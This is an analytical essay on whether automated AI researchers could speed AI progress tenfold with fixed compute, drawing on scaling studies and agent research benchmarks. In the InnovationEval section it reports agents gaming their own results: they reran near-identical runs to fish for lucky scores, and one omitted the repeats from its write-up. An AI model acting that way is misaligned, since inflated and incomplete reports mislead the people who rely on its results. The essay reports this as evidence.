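K is research compute and T is the year's training compute, as in their regressions, and E is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. x is 1 if a test has to be as large as the final run, and 1,000 if researchers can extrapolate accurately from tests a thousandth of that size. In 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs, so with an x of 1,000 it could have run at most 9,000 tests.

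A large x doesn't remove the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu point out that if x is constant, it has no effect on whether an intelligence explosion happens. Researchers already extrapolate from small tests, so today's pace of progress already includes the benefit. With fixed compute and the same x, the lab could still run 9,000 tests a year, but 100 million automated researchers would have to share them. In this model, better software doesn't change the number of tests either, because it makes the tests and the final runs more productive by the same factor.

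Raising x would let researchers learn more from the same compute, which would raise the speed ceiling in proportion. If extra labour can't replace experiments at all, researchers have to raise x tenfold to reach a tenfold pace. To keep up that pace in the earlier example, where each OOM of progress needs three times as many experiments as the last, they would have to triple x with every OOM. A lab that starts by extrapolating from runs a thousandth the size of its largest would have to extrapolate from runs about an 80,000th the size by the fifth OOM.

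### Gains that grow with scale

Sceptics doubt that x can rise so far, because some improvements are worth much more in large models than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured this for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They trained small Transformers and small LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a design that the Transformer replaced). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

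The gap widens because the two designs have different scaling exponents, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. As a result, the Transformer's advantage almost doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. The extrapolated advantage is about 77-fold for training runs of 2017's size. For runs of 2023's size, it is about 350-fold, even for a Transformer with older settings.

Gundlach and colleagues also tested later refinements to the Transformer. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the savings hardly changed with scale. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the Transformer's, gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. A lab that tests many small improvements separately will therefore overestimate their combined effect.

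Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or 3.5 OOMs. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction contribute 3.1 of those OOMs, and both give larger gains at larger scale. For very small models, the total gain is less than a hundredfold, even with allowances for better data and other changes the researchers did not test.

They may have understated the effect for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, by crediting them with a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which this gain grows with scale, though the studies differ on its size. One estimates a 7-fold gain for a run of 10²² arithmetic operations, and the other estimates a 20-fold gain for a run of 10²⁰.

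However, the larger figures depend on a long extrapolation. The models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and training runs at 2023 scale used roughly five OOMs more compute than the experiments. If the difference between the two exponents is off by a quarter, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho takes the result seriously but calls the extrapolation heroic.

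The study also offers an argument against the sceptics, because the Transformer's growing advantage was already visible in tiny experiments. The final runs took three days on eight of Nvidia's older V100 chips. A lab that tests an idea at several small sizes and compares how quickly performance improves with size can therefore sometimes detect a gain that grows with scale, which a single small test would miss.

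But Gundlach and colleagues knew in advance which design had won. Researchers looking for the next Transformer would have to tune every candidate and fit a curve to its results. Some candidates might lose to the baseline in every test the researchers had enough compute to run, and win only in much larger models.

### Progress when training runs stop growing

Scale also affects how much a lab gains from an idea it has already found. A company with no new chips can't make its largest training runs much bigger, so it misses the gains from applying older ideas at larger scale. Past rates of algorithmic progress include those gains.

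Research on image recognition suggests how much scale affects estimates of algorithmic progress. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, as Gundlach and colleagues note, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated progress across models of growing scale and found that efficiency doubled about every nine months. The two studies used different methods, so scale may not explain the whole gap.

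Forethought makes a similar comparison for language models between 2017 and 2025, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency doubled about every seven months with compute growing as it did, but only about every 13 months with compute held at 10¹⁸ operations. Almost all of the progress at fixed compute came from the switch to Transformers.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found an even lower figure by experiment. They trained models with public methods and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ operations for each model. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and newer data cut it by a factor of 12. Together they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year.

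| What was measured | Time for efficiency to double | OOMs in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Image models, fixed performance | about 16 months | 2.3 |
| Image models, growing scale | about 9 months | 4.0 |
| Language models, fixed compute (Forethought) | about 13 months | 2.8 |
| Language models, growing compute (Forethought) | about 7 months | 5.2 |
| Language models, small runs (Patel and Han) | about 18 months | 2.0 |

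If these rates also apply to large models, ten years of progress without growth in training compute would yield 2 to 3 OOMs. Automated researchers working ten times as fast as people would make that much progress in a year, and they would have to work about 20 times as fast to reach 5 OOMs. No one has measured the rate at a fixed frontier scale, though, and public methods probably lag behind what the labs know.

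Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) · T

A is the quality of the lab's algorithms and T is its training compute. While A is below T, better algorithms make the model more capable. Once A reaches T, better algorithms don't help until the lab gets more compute.

They also suggest a more hopeful reading of the history, in which labs may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing and had little reason to look for anything else. A lab with a fixed budget could have its automated researchers look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academics already do to some extent.

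Ho suspects that large gains at fixed compute are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them. This argument is less convincing if the leading labs hardly looked for them. But academics have worked with small budgets for years, and progress at small scale was still slow. Ho puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15 per cent.

On the other hand, Forethought suggests that each new level of compute could open up improvements that were undetectable before. If an intelligence explosion starts when labs already have very large clusters, there might then be more improvements to find than past research at smaller scales implies.

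### How often small tests pick the winner

A more direct way to estimate x is to test the same choices in small and large models and compare the rankings. Researchers use the term "decision accuracy" for the share of pairs in which the choice that does better in small models also does better in large ones.

Small experiments predict well which training data will work in larger models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared models of 37 million parameters with models of 760 million, which used about 380 times as much compute. Datasets that gave a low loss in the small models also gave a low loss in the large ones, although the correlation was a little weaker on some tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. This supports an x in the hundreds for choosing data, but even the larger models were far below frontier size.

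Small experiments predict large-model results less well as the difference in model size grows. In *Data Mixture Optimization* (2025), results from smaller models helped predict how larger ones would do, but adding results from much smaller models did not improve the predictions. *Signal and Noise* (2025) also reports that on some benchmarks, models do no better than chance until they have been trained with a lot of compute. Small experiments on those benchmarks can't show which method is better.

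Small experiments have a mixed record of predicting how well optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training, work in large models. *OmniOpt* (2026) ranked optimizers in eight combinations of model design and size. SOAP kept a similar rank in all eight, so a small test would have predicted its rank in larger models well. The rank of Muon, another recent optimizer, depended on the model's design, and results for some others consistently failed to carry over.

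OpenAI's 2020 scaling law is an example of a result from small models that did not transfer to large ones. Jared Kaplan and colleagues were working out how a lab should divide extra compute between a larger model and more training data. They recommended putting most of it into a larger model, but DeepMind's Chinchilla work found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the models Kaplan and his colleagues used, some parameters they left out of the count, and a learning-rate warm-up that they kept the same length in every run.

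Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much extra compute this mistake requires. At 10¹⁹ operations the two rules do almost equally well, so comparing them directly at that size would not have revealed the error. In training runs of the size done in 2023, a lab that followed the old rule needed 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

Some gains shrink with scale. Removing low-quality text from the training data helps small models, but Forethought cites a paper which finds that with enough compute it is best to remove nothing. Patel and Han suspect that their twelvefold gain from data would also be smaller in large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. But they think small tests miss the main benefit of many new methods, which is to stop very large runs from breaking down.

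People who train frontier models see such failures often. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Even when small tests are accurate, many larger tests remain to be run, because most ideas fail. Suppose that 30 ideas in 1,000 would work in large models and that small tests are right 90 per cent of the time. The small tests then pass 27 of the good ideas and 97 of the bad ones, so the lab has to run larger tests on 124. If automated researchers raised the accuracy to 99 per cent, only about 39 ideas would pass, and the lab would need about a third as many of the larger tests, which use the most compute.

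### What past innovations cost

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025).

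About half of the innovations needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half needed no more than eight H100 chips. The largest data centre in March 2026 had the equivalent of more than 80,000 times as many chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers know the result will be the same without training a model.

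The Transformer was among the innovations that took less compute to develop. Training all the models for the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a tenth of the compute used to develop a later method for speeding up part of the Transformer's calculation. So a small team could find the innovation that gained most from scale in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis.

These figures understate how much compute innovation takes in practice. Barnett counted only the successful papers, so he left out failed ideas, abandoned early versions and most of the later work that showed the methods still helped in larger models. He also had no access to what companies keep secret. His results are good evidence that researchers can discover many important methods with little compute, but weak evidence that so little is enough to tell which methods will still help in larger models.

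### Fewer near-frontier experiments, but no slowdown

In the Forethought note that sets out his middle view, Davidson argues from history that near-frontier experiments can't be essential. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over ten years. If progress depended on that number, it should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

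This is a good argument against the strictest form of the objection, in which x never changes and adding researchers can't make up for running fewer experiments at all. But progress could have continued for other reasons. The number of researchers grew a great deal, which could have made up for a moderate shortage of experiments. A leading lab could also have kept its number of experiments steady by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

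Part of the progress may have come from larger training runs, since the Transformer's advantage increases with scale. A lab with fixed compute would not get that part.

Better data is another candidate. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge contrasts Meta's Llama 2, which learned mostly from ordinary web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test questions. Companies can buy or generate such data without many near-frontier experiments. Ho adds that capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 article even though training compute didn't grow much, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

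Davidson's explanation is that x has risen because researchers can extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of a lab's compute. Barnett's data partly support this. Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the compute used to develop new methods grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold. Relative to the largest models, the experiments behind a typical innovation shrank by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or more than a hundredfold over ten years. Within Barnett's margin of error, the ten-year figure could range from sevenfold to over 2,000-fold.

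That applies only to discovering new methods. The larger tests that confirm them may have grown as fast as the frontier. The tenfold claim also requires a very large rise in x. In the example at the start of this section, x has to rise about 80-fold in a year to keep up the pace, which is close to what Barnett's central figure implies for a whole decade of human research.

### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

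Most of this evidence concerns pretraining, but much of the recent progress has come from post-training. Post-training covers everything a lab does to a model after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems. Researchers know much less about how post-training results from small experiments carry over to large models.

Reinforcement learning has a minimum scale, because a model has to succeed occasionally before training can reward the success. A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 64 attempts. If it solves the problem only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of even one success in 64 is under 1 per cent, and the model learns almost nothing. Ho thinks that training on human feedback and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time with models as small as GPT-2, in which case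 a small test would have led a lab to reject both methods.

Above that minimum, small tests can work well. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared five training settings on Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using school-level mathematics problems. The reported correlations imply that the two models' rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring settings, so the small model's results put nine of the ten possible pairs in the correct order. The exceptions could be serious, since high learning rates that looked promising on the small model made the large one overfit, meaning it learned its training problems too closely. The test was also narrow, covering only five settings and a 14-fold difference in size.

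Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning probably grow strongly with scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. This is partly because the main benefit of reinforcement learning is probably on tasks unlike those the model trained on, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that benefit.

As with other small tests, x rises if new methods need only a fixed level of capability, because better software keeps reducing the compute needed to train a model of that level. If each new method works only on models close to the current best, reinforcement learning tests still save compute, because researchers can start many of them from a large model that the lab has already trained. That saving shrinks as labs put more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

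## Would automated researchers choose and run better experiments?

Even if tests can't get much smaller, a lab could learn more from its chips by choosing better experiments and ruining fewer of them. In 2024, Aschenbrenner's colleagues guessed that careful work alone would cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 10. Since then, several groups have given AI agents a research problem and a budget of chip time, and published what the agents did.

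### How much better the best people are

The best-known estimate of how much human research talent affects the speed of progress comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). Kokotajlo and Lifland are forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. They asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary companies with the same compute, one where every researcher and engineer is as good as the company's best and one where everyone is as good as its median. Eight people answered between November 2024 and March 2025, and their median guess was that the first company would progress 6.25 times as fast. For research judgement without engineering skill, the median guess was 3.25 times.

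Eight friends are not a representative sample, and none of them has seen a company staffed only by its best people. They may also have credited individuals for results that came as much from a good project or a large share of the chips. The high salaries that labs pay top researchers suggest that the differences between researchers are real, but don't show how much compute a top researcher saves.

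With a fixed experiment budget, the 3.25 for judgement matters more than the 6.25 for engineering, because automated researchers would supply more engineering than a lab could use. A real lab already employs some of its best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland halve the gap on a logarithmic scale, which reduces 6.25 to its square root, 2.5. The same step reduces 3.25 to 1.8. A lab whose automated researchers all had the judgement of its best person would then learn about 1.8 times as much from each unit of compute. At a σ of 0.7, that would raise the speed ceiling from 5 to 9.

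To reach a factor of ten through judgement alone, automated researchers would have to surpass the best human researcher by about one and a half times the gap between the best and the median on the survey's scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI systems to get that far. They see no sign that human talent levels off at the top, and they speculate that a population a thousand or a million times larger would include someone who could match the progress of today's best researchers with a tenth of the compute. The survey can't support this, because its respondents were comparing colleagues.

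Copies of one model also share its blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would reduce a lab's speed to between 25 and 95 per cent of what it would otherwise be. In the middle of that range, the loss would roughly cancel the gain from giving every researcher the best researcher's judgement.

They still forecast a 25-fold speed-up on fixed hardware from AI systems that match the best human researcher, work 30 times faster and are 30 times as numerous. Two methods based on surveys of researchers gave about this number. A third multiplied separate estimates for each source of improvement, including earlier debugging, smaller experiments and better judgement, and gave 417, which they considered too high. The five researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* showed the same tendency. Aschenbrenner's case also depends on combining several savings,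 so it may overstate the total in the same way.

### Open-ended research on a budget

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can carry out a research project from first idea to final result. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first attempt in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the paper, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, which is 100 to 200 times what each automated researcher would get in a year if OpenAI's 2024 compute budget were split among 100 million of them.

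Neither model found a method comparable to SDPO. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gains, apparently by copying older methods from memory.

On a more generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the gains, but it also made training significantly slower. Owen and Bye got the lower figure of 15 per cent by comparing scores after similar amounts of training time and counting only the part of Sol's method that was within the scope of the task. The lower figure is the better measure for a lab with a fixed number of chips, because a slower method occupies the chips for longer.

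When they stopped making progress, both agents also wasted part of their budgets repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. If ten runs of the same method differ only by random error, the best will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true score. According to the transcripts, both agents knew that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was only fishing for a better result, and Sol left the repeats out of its write-up. A lab with thousands of such agents would use compute producing false discoveries and then more compute checking them.

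Besides lacking ideas, the models also had trouble implementing a known method. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several failed experiments. Even when Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, it did not match the published result.

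The test sets a high bar because Owen and Bye picked SDPO after it had succeeded, and most research projects don't produce such a success. A good human team with 3,000 GPU-hours and the same instructions might also have failed to match it. The result shows that these agents can't reliably do the whole job, but not how much worse than people they are at using compute.

Peter Kirgis and colleagues used human experts as judges instead. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and AI model access to answer the same questions. Those researchers reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

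Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and did not fundamentally change course after that. They requested AI reviews, which identified many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later found, and responded by adding caveats. Both agents had spent less than half of their budget for AI models when they stopped, with hours left before the deadline.

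More compute would not have helped much here, since the agents did not use the resources they had. They trusted small tests that were too poor to settle the question, and any lab that runs smaller experiments to save compute risks the same mistake. *InnovatorBench* (Wu et al., 2026) had found similar impatience and poor use of resources in models from 2025.

Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Some of the people who ran the study are well-known sceptics of rapid self-improvement, though they recruited collaborators who disagree with them. The software around the model may also matter, because it governs how an agent keeps notes, tracks its budget and asks for reviews.

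### Speedruns

Agents do much better when measuring success takes little time and compute. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The best entries take less than two minutes, so contestants can test many ideas. One of those ideas led to the Muon optimizer, which researchers have since used widely.

METR used the contest to measure what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The agent gives better value for money only below that budget. Two prolific contestants told METR how long their improvements had taken. Their answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

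METR then started six agent runs from a record set in March 2026. After more than $10,000 of spending, the estimated horizons were between zero and $3,000. At METR's human rate, $3,000 buys a 1.2 per cent gain. The apparent gains from the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but METR thinks the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 70 per cent of the best models' changes.

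Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR had given the agents constant access to four machines with H100 chips and thinks the agents used them inefficiently. The human figure covers only labour, so the comparison includes the cost of compute for agents but apparently not for people. METR argues that a cheaper set-up would not change the horizons much, because the agents' progress levelled off.

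METR explains this pattern by comparing an agent to an apple picker who can reach only up to a certain height. The agent picks the apples within reach faster and more cheaply than a person would, but once they are gone, more time in the same orchard yields almost nothing. If that is right, an agent's first few hours of work are a poor predictor of what it would achieve in a year, and a lab that runs a million copies would mostly get the same results sooner.

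Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a more favourable result on a related contest, which counts training steps instead of time. The AI company tested 18 models in 153 runs, each on eight H200 chips without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 steps, and people have reduced this to 2,600. The table gives the best result for some of the models.

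| Model | Steps needed after one day | Share of the gap to the human record | Final best | Share of the gap | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 41% | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 36% | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 24% | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 16% | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 19% | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
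| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

In one day on the same chips, Fable 5 saved five times as many steps as GPT-5.5. This is some of the best evidence for Aschenbrenner's second reply, because it shows that a more capable researcher can get much more out of a fixed amount of compute. The models' order hardly changed when Prime Intellect compared them after equal numbers of experiments instead of equal times, so the difference did not come mainly from how many experiments each model ran.

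The models also had similar ideas, and most of the difference came from how they tested those ideas. Weaker models dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea had failed. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests on three random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training) and used eight only when the result seemed worth confirming. They also returned to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent discovered that results vary slightly even with the same seed. They vary much more between seeds, so an agent can detect a small difference between two recipes by comparing them on one seed, without extra runs.

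Aschenbrenner had predicted savings of this kind. But the agents knew that a better recipe existed, and none found a fundamentally new method. Everything that worked resembled ideas already in the literature. METR's agents, by contrast, started near the record, where people had already used up many of the known ideas. That probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

Fable 5's progress also slowed. If every step uses the same compute, it gained 0.04 OOMs of efficiency on the first day, a rate of about 14 OOMs a year. Over the following week, the rate fell to about 2 OOMs a year, less than half of what the tenfold claim requires. These rates come from a single run on a very small model, so they are only illustrative, but they show that extrapolating from the first day would be very misleading.

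Anthropic has reported even larger gains on tasks with a clear score. Whenever it releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

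In another project, Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two researchers had taken about a week to close 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to the large models Anthropic uses in its products.

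One test suggests that records remain hard for AI models to beat. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which models tried to train an image classifier faster without losing accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the best existing solution, which takes 1.98 seconds, so the testers started them from an older one that takes 2.59 seconds.

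If agents were already making such improvements routinely, the improvements should appear in the public record. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and some acceleration in mathematics, but no dramatic acceleration in optimisation problems. METR adds that labs may be keeping such discoveries private, which is quite likely for improvements in training.

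### Choosing the next experiment

The LessWrong post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* separates strategic taste, which means choosing the right research direction, from tactical taste, which means finding a way to make progress in it. Speedruns mostly test tactical taste because their goal is fixed in advance. A lab that chooses the wrong direction can use a large part of its compute on careful experiments that produce nothing useful.

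Anthropic tested a choice somewhere between the two. It searched records of its researchers' work with Claude from January to March 2026 for moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It showed several Claude models everything up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the AI's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion in 64 per cent of 129 cases, compared with 51 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025.

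Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64 per cent does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In a footnote, Anthropic reports that for 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. On these figures, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestions more than half the time overall only if more than two thirds of the researchers' choices had been poor.

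The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, because Anthropic tested both models on the same moments. But a Claude model judged the answers, nobody carried out the suggested steps, and it is unknown how much compute, if any, a better next step would save.

Predictions of experimental results are easier to score. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas from published papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The model was trained on 6,000 such pairs and could search the literature. It was right 64 per cent of the time on ideas about language processing, compared with 49 per cent for human experts. It reached 77 per cent on the full set of test pairs and 64 per cent on unpublished ideas. Standard models without this training did no better than chance.

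Even a modestly accurate predictor can save a lot of compute when most ideas fail. Suppose again that 30 ideas in 1,000 would work, and that a lab has enough compute to test only 30. If it picks at random, it will probably test one that works. If idea quality and prediction errors both follow bell curves, a predictor that picks the better idea in 64 per cent of pairs would include about five working ideas among the 30. One that picks the better idea in 77 per cent of pairs would include about twelve.

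Labs don't pick at random, though. The experts in the study did no better than chance, but they were judging other people's ideas, and a lab's senior researchers probably know much more about their own systems. If their choices already yield five working ideas, a predictor that finds twelve would find 2.4 times as many. The predictor learned from published papers, which mostly describe methods that worked. A lab could train a better one on its own records, including the failures, as Aschenbrenner suggests. The lab would still have to run experiments to confirm the predictions, and a model trained on past results may do worst on ideas unlike any in its data.

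### Measuring what agents get out of compute

None of these results refutes the tenfold claim, because it is about AI systems that can do a researcher's whole job. An agent that stops with half its budget unspent can't do that job, so its failures are weak evidence about one that can. Agents are also improving quickly. OpenAI estimates that they completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March.

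The successes don't confirm the claim either. Most come from tasks that can be scored quickly and with little compute, and agents found many of the gains by applying known ideas. Even full automation would guarantee only that AI systems match human researchers. They might choose experiments no better than the people they replace, in which case more copies would help only as far as labour can substitute for compute. The tenfold claim holds only if automated researchers learn much more from each experiment than people do, or can replace most experiments with thought.

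The most direct measure would be the gain per GPU-hour, compared with human experts. Both would start from the same code and try to reach the same improvement. Their relative efficiency would then be

advantage = GPU-hours the experts need / GPU-hours the agents need

An advantage of 10 would support Aschenbrenner's number, and an advantage of 1 would mean that agents only do the same research faster. The organisers would have to include failed runs in the count and confirm the gains with new seeds and in a larger model. They would also need to test several budgets. METR notes that in two earlier benchmarks, RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so the result could depend heavily on the budget chosen.

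The speedruns come closest to providing such a figure. Fable 5 used about 1,670 GPU-hours to cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726. If the human contestants used ten times as much for the same improvement, including failed attempts, Fable 5 was ten times as efficient with compute. There appears to be no public total of the contestants' GPU time. Even with one, the comparison would favour Fable 5, which may have learned from earlier contestants' work during training. A fair test would need a problem whose solutions neither side had seen.

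OpenAI has published a rough substitute for this measure. It asked its researchers what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months, and reports a median answer of 30 per cent of their team's compute. If they are right, a team with agents and 70 per cent of its compute does about as well as a team with all of its compute and no agents, so the agents make compute about 1.4 times as productive. If agents made compute ten times as productive, the same researchers should be willing to give up 90 per cent of it. These answers are only opinions, and they come from employees of a company that sells such agents.

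## Do efficiency gains enlarge the experiment budget?

Aschenbrenner's third reply in Situational Awareness is that efficiency gains reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab can run more of them. The lab can then learn more even if its researchers get no better at choosing experiments. How much this helps depends on whether experiments can keep using models of the same quality, and on how many chips the automated researchers need.

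### When software multiplies both inputs

The speed ceiling rests on an assumption that is easy to overlook. Better software adds automated labour, because each researcher takes less compute to run, but it leaves experiment compute at 1. In the online discussion of Whitfill and Wu's paper, a commenter objected that software should multiply both. Let S be the level of software, C the chips used for experiments, and N the number of automated researchers that the other chips could run with today's software. Research input is then

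F(S·C, S·N) = S · F(C, N)

where F is the formula for research output. The two sides are equal because doubling both inputs in that formula doubles the output, whatever the value of σ.

Suppose α and σ are both 0.5. If software becomes ten times better but adds only labour, research runs 1.8 times as fast, and further software gains can't push it past twice today's pace. If each experiment also needs only a tenth as much compute, research runs ten times as fast, because both inputs grow equally and a low σ matters only when one outgrows the other.

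More input doesn't guarantee acceleration, because improvements still get harder to find. In the notation of Davidson and Houlden's model, progress now keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β, whatever the value of σ. This condition is much easier to meet than Whitfill and Wu's, which requires β to be negative when σ is below 1.

The benefit of efficiency gains is also easy to overstate, because Davidson and Houlden based β on past progress. If better software reduces the compute that experiments need, it was already doing so then, and researchers needed that help to keep up the pace. Improvements must therefore have been getting harder to find faster than the estimate of β suggests. With the central values, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25, and including the benefit without correcting β makes each doubling of software take 22 per cent less time than the last, instead of 3 per cent. The correction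 adds αλ, or 0.3, to β, which brings the figure back to 3 per cent. Efficiency gains can still keep a low σ from stopping the feedback loop, but if σ is 1, they add nothing that the historical estimates don't already include.

The argument also implies that the raw-compute estimate of σ is too high. A reply on behalf of the paper accepted this and re-estimated σ, assuming that efficiency doubles every eight months. The estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which probably explains the 0.89 among the published variants.

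Others in the discussion doubted that the two inputs would grow at the same rate. Most experiments have consisted of training, while automated researchers run on inference, and making one more efficient does not necessarily make the other more efficient. If σ is below 1 and the two kinds of efficiency improve separately, the slower one limits progress, and the loop sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. Reinforcement learning may bring the two rates of improvement closer together, because experiments on it consist largely of inference.

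### When experiments grow with the largest models

The argument fails in Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version, where better software leaves the number of tests unchanged.

The lab in the earlier example can run 9,000 tests a year, each using a thousandth as much compute as its largest run. If that run takes 100 units of compute, each test takes 0.1 units and all the tests together take 900. Then the lab's software becomes ten times more efficient.

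| What a useful test requires | Compute per test | Tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 0.1 units | 9,000 |
| After: a model as capable as before | 0.01 units | 90,000 |
| After: a thousandth of the largest run | 0.1 units | 9,000 |
| After: halfway between, on a logarithmic scale | 0.032 units | about 28,000 |

If experiments have to stay at a thousandth of the compute of the largest training run, efficiency gains let each one train a much better model. But the largest model improves too, and the lab learns no more about it than it did before.

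The commenter replied that the lab doesn't have to train a better model every time. It can keep its largest model at the same capability and train it with less and less compute. In the example, the largest run would shrink to 10 units, and the lab could run 99,000 tests. The lab would then have a vast number of automated researchers that need little compute, and they could work out how to train a far more capable model.

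There would be more of these researchers, but they would be no smarter. The standard models treat number and ability as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible for AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If they were interchangeable, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, the OpenAI researcher whom Aschenbrenner imagines copying 100 million times. The objection is weaker if each copy can already do everything a human researcher does. But if frontier capabilities stay fixed, automated researchers still can't gain the better judgement they would need to get much more from each test.

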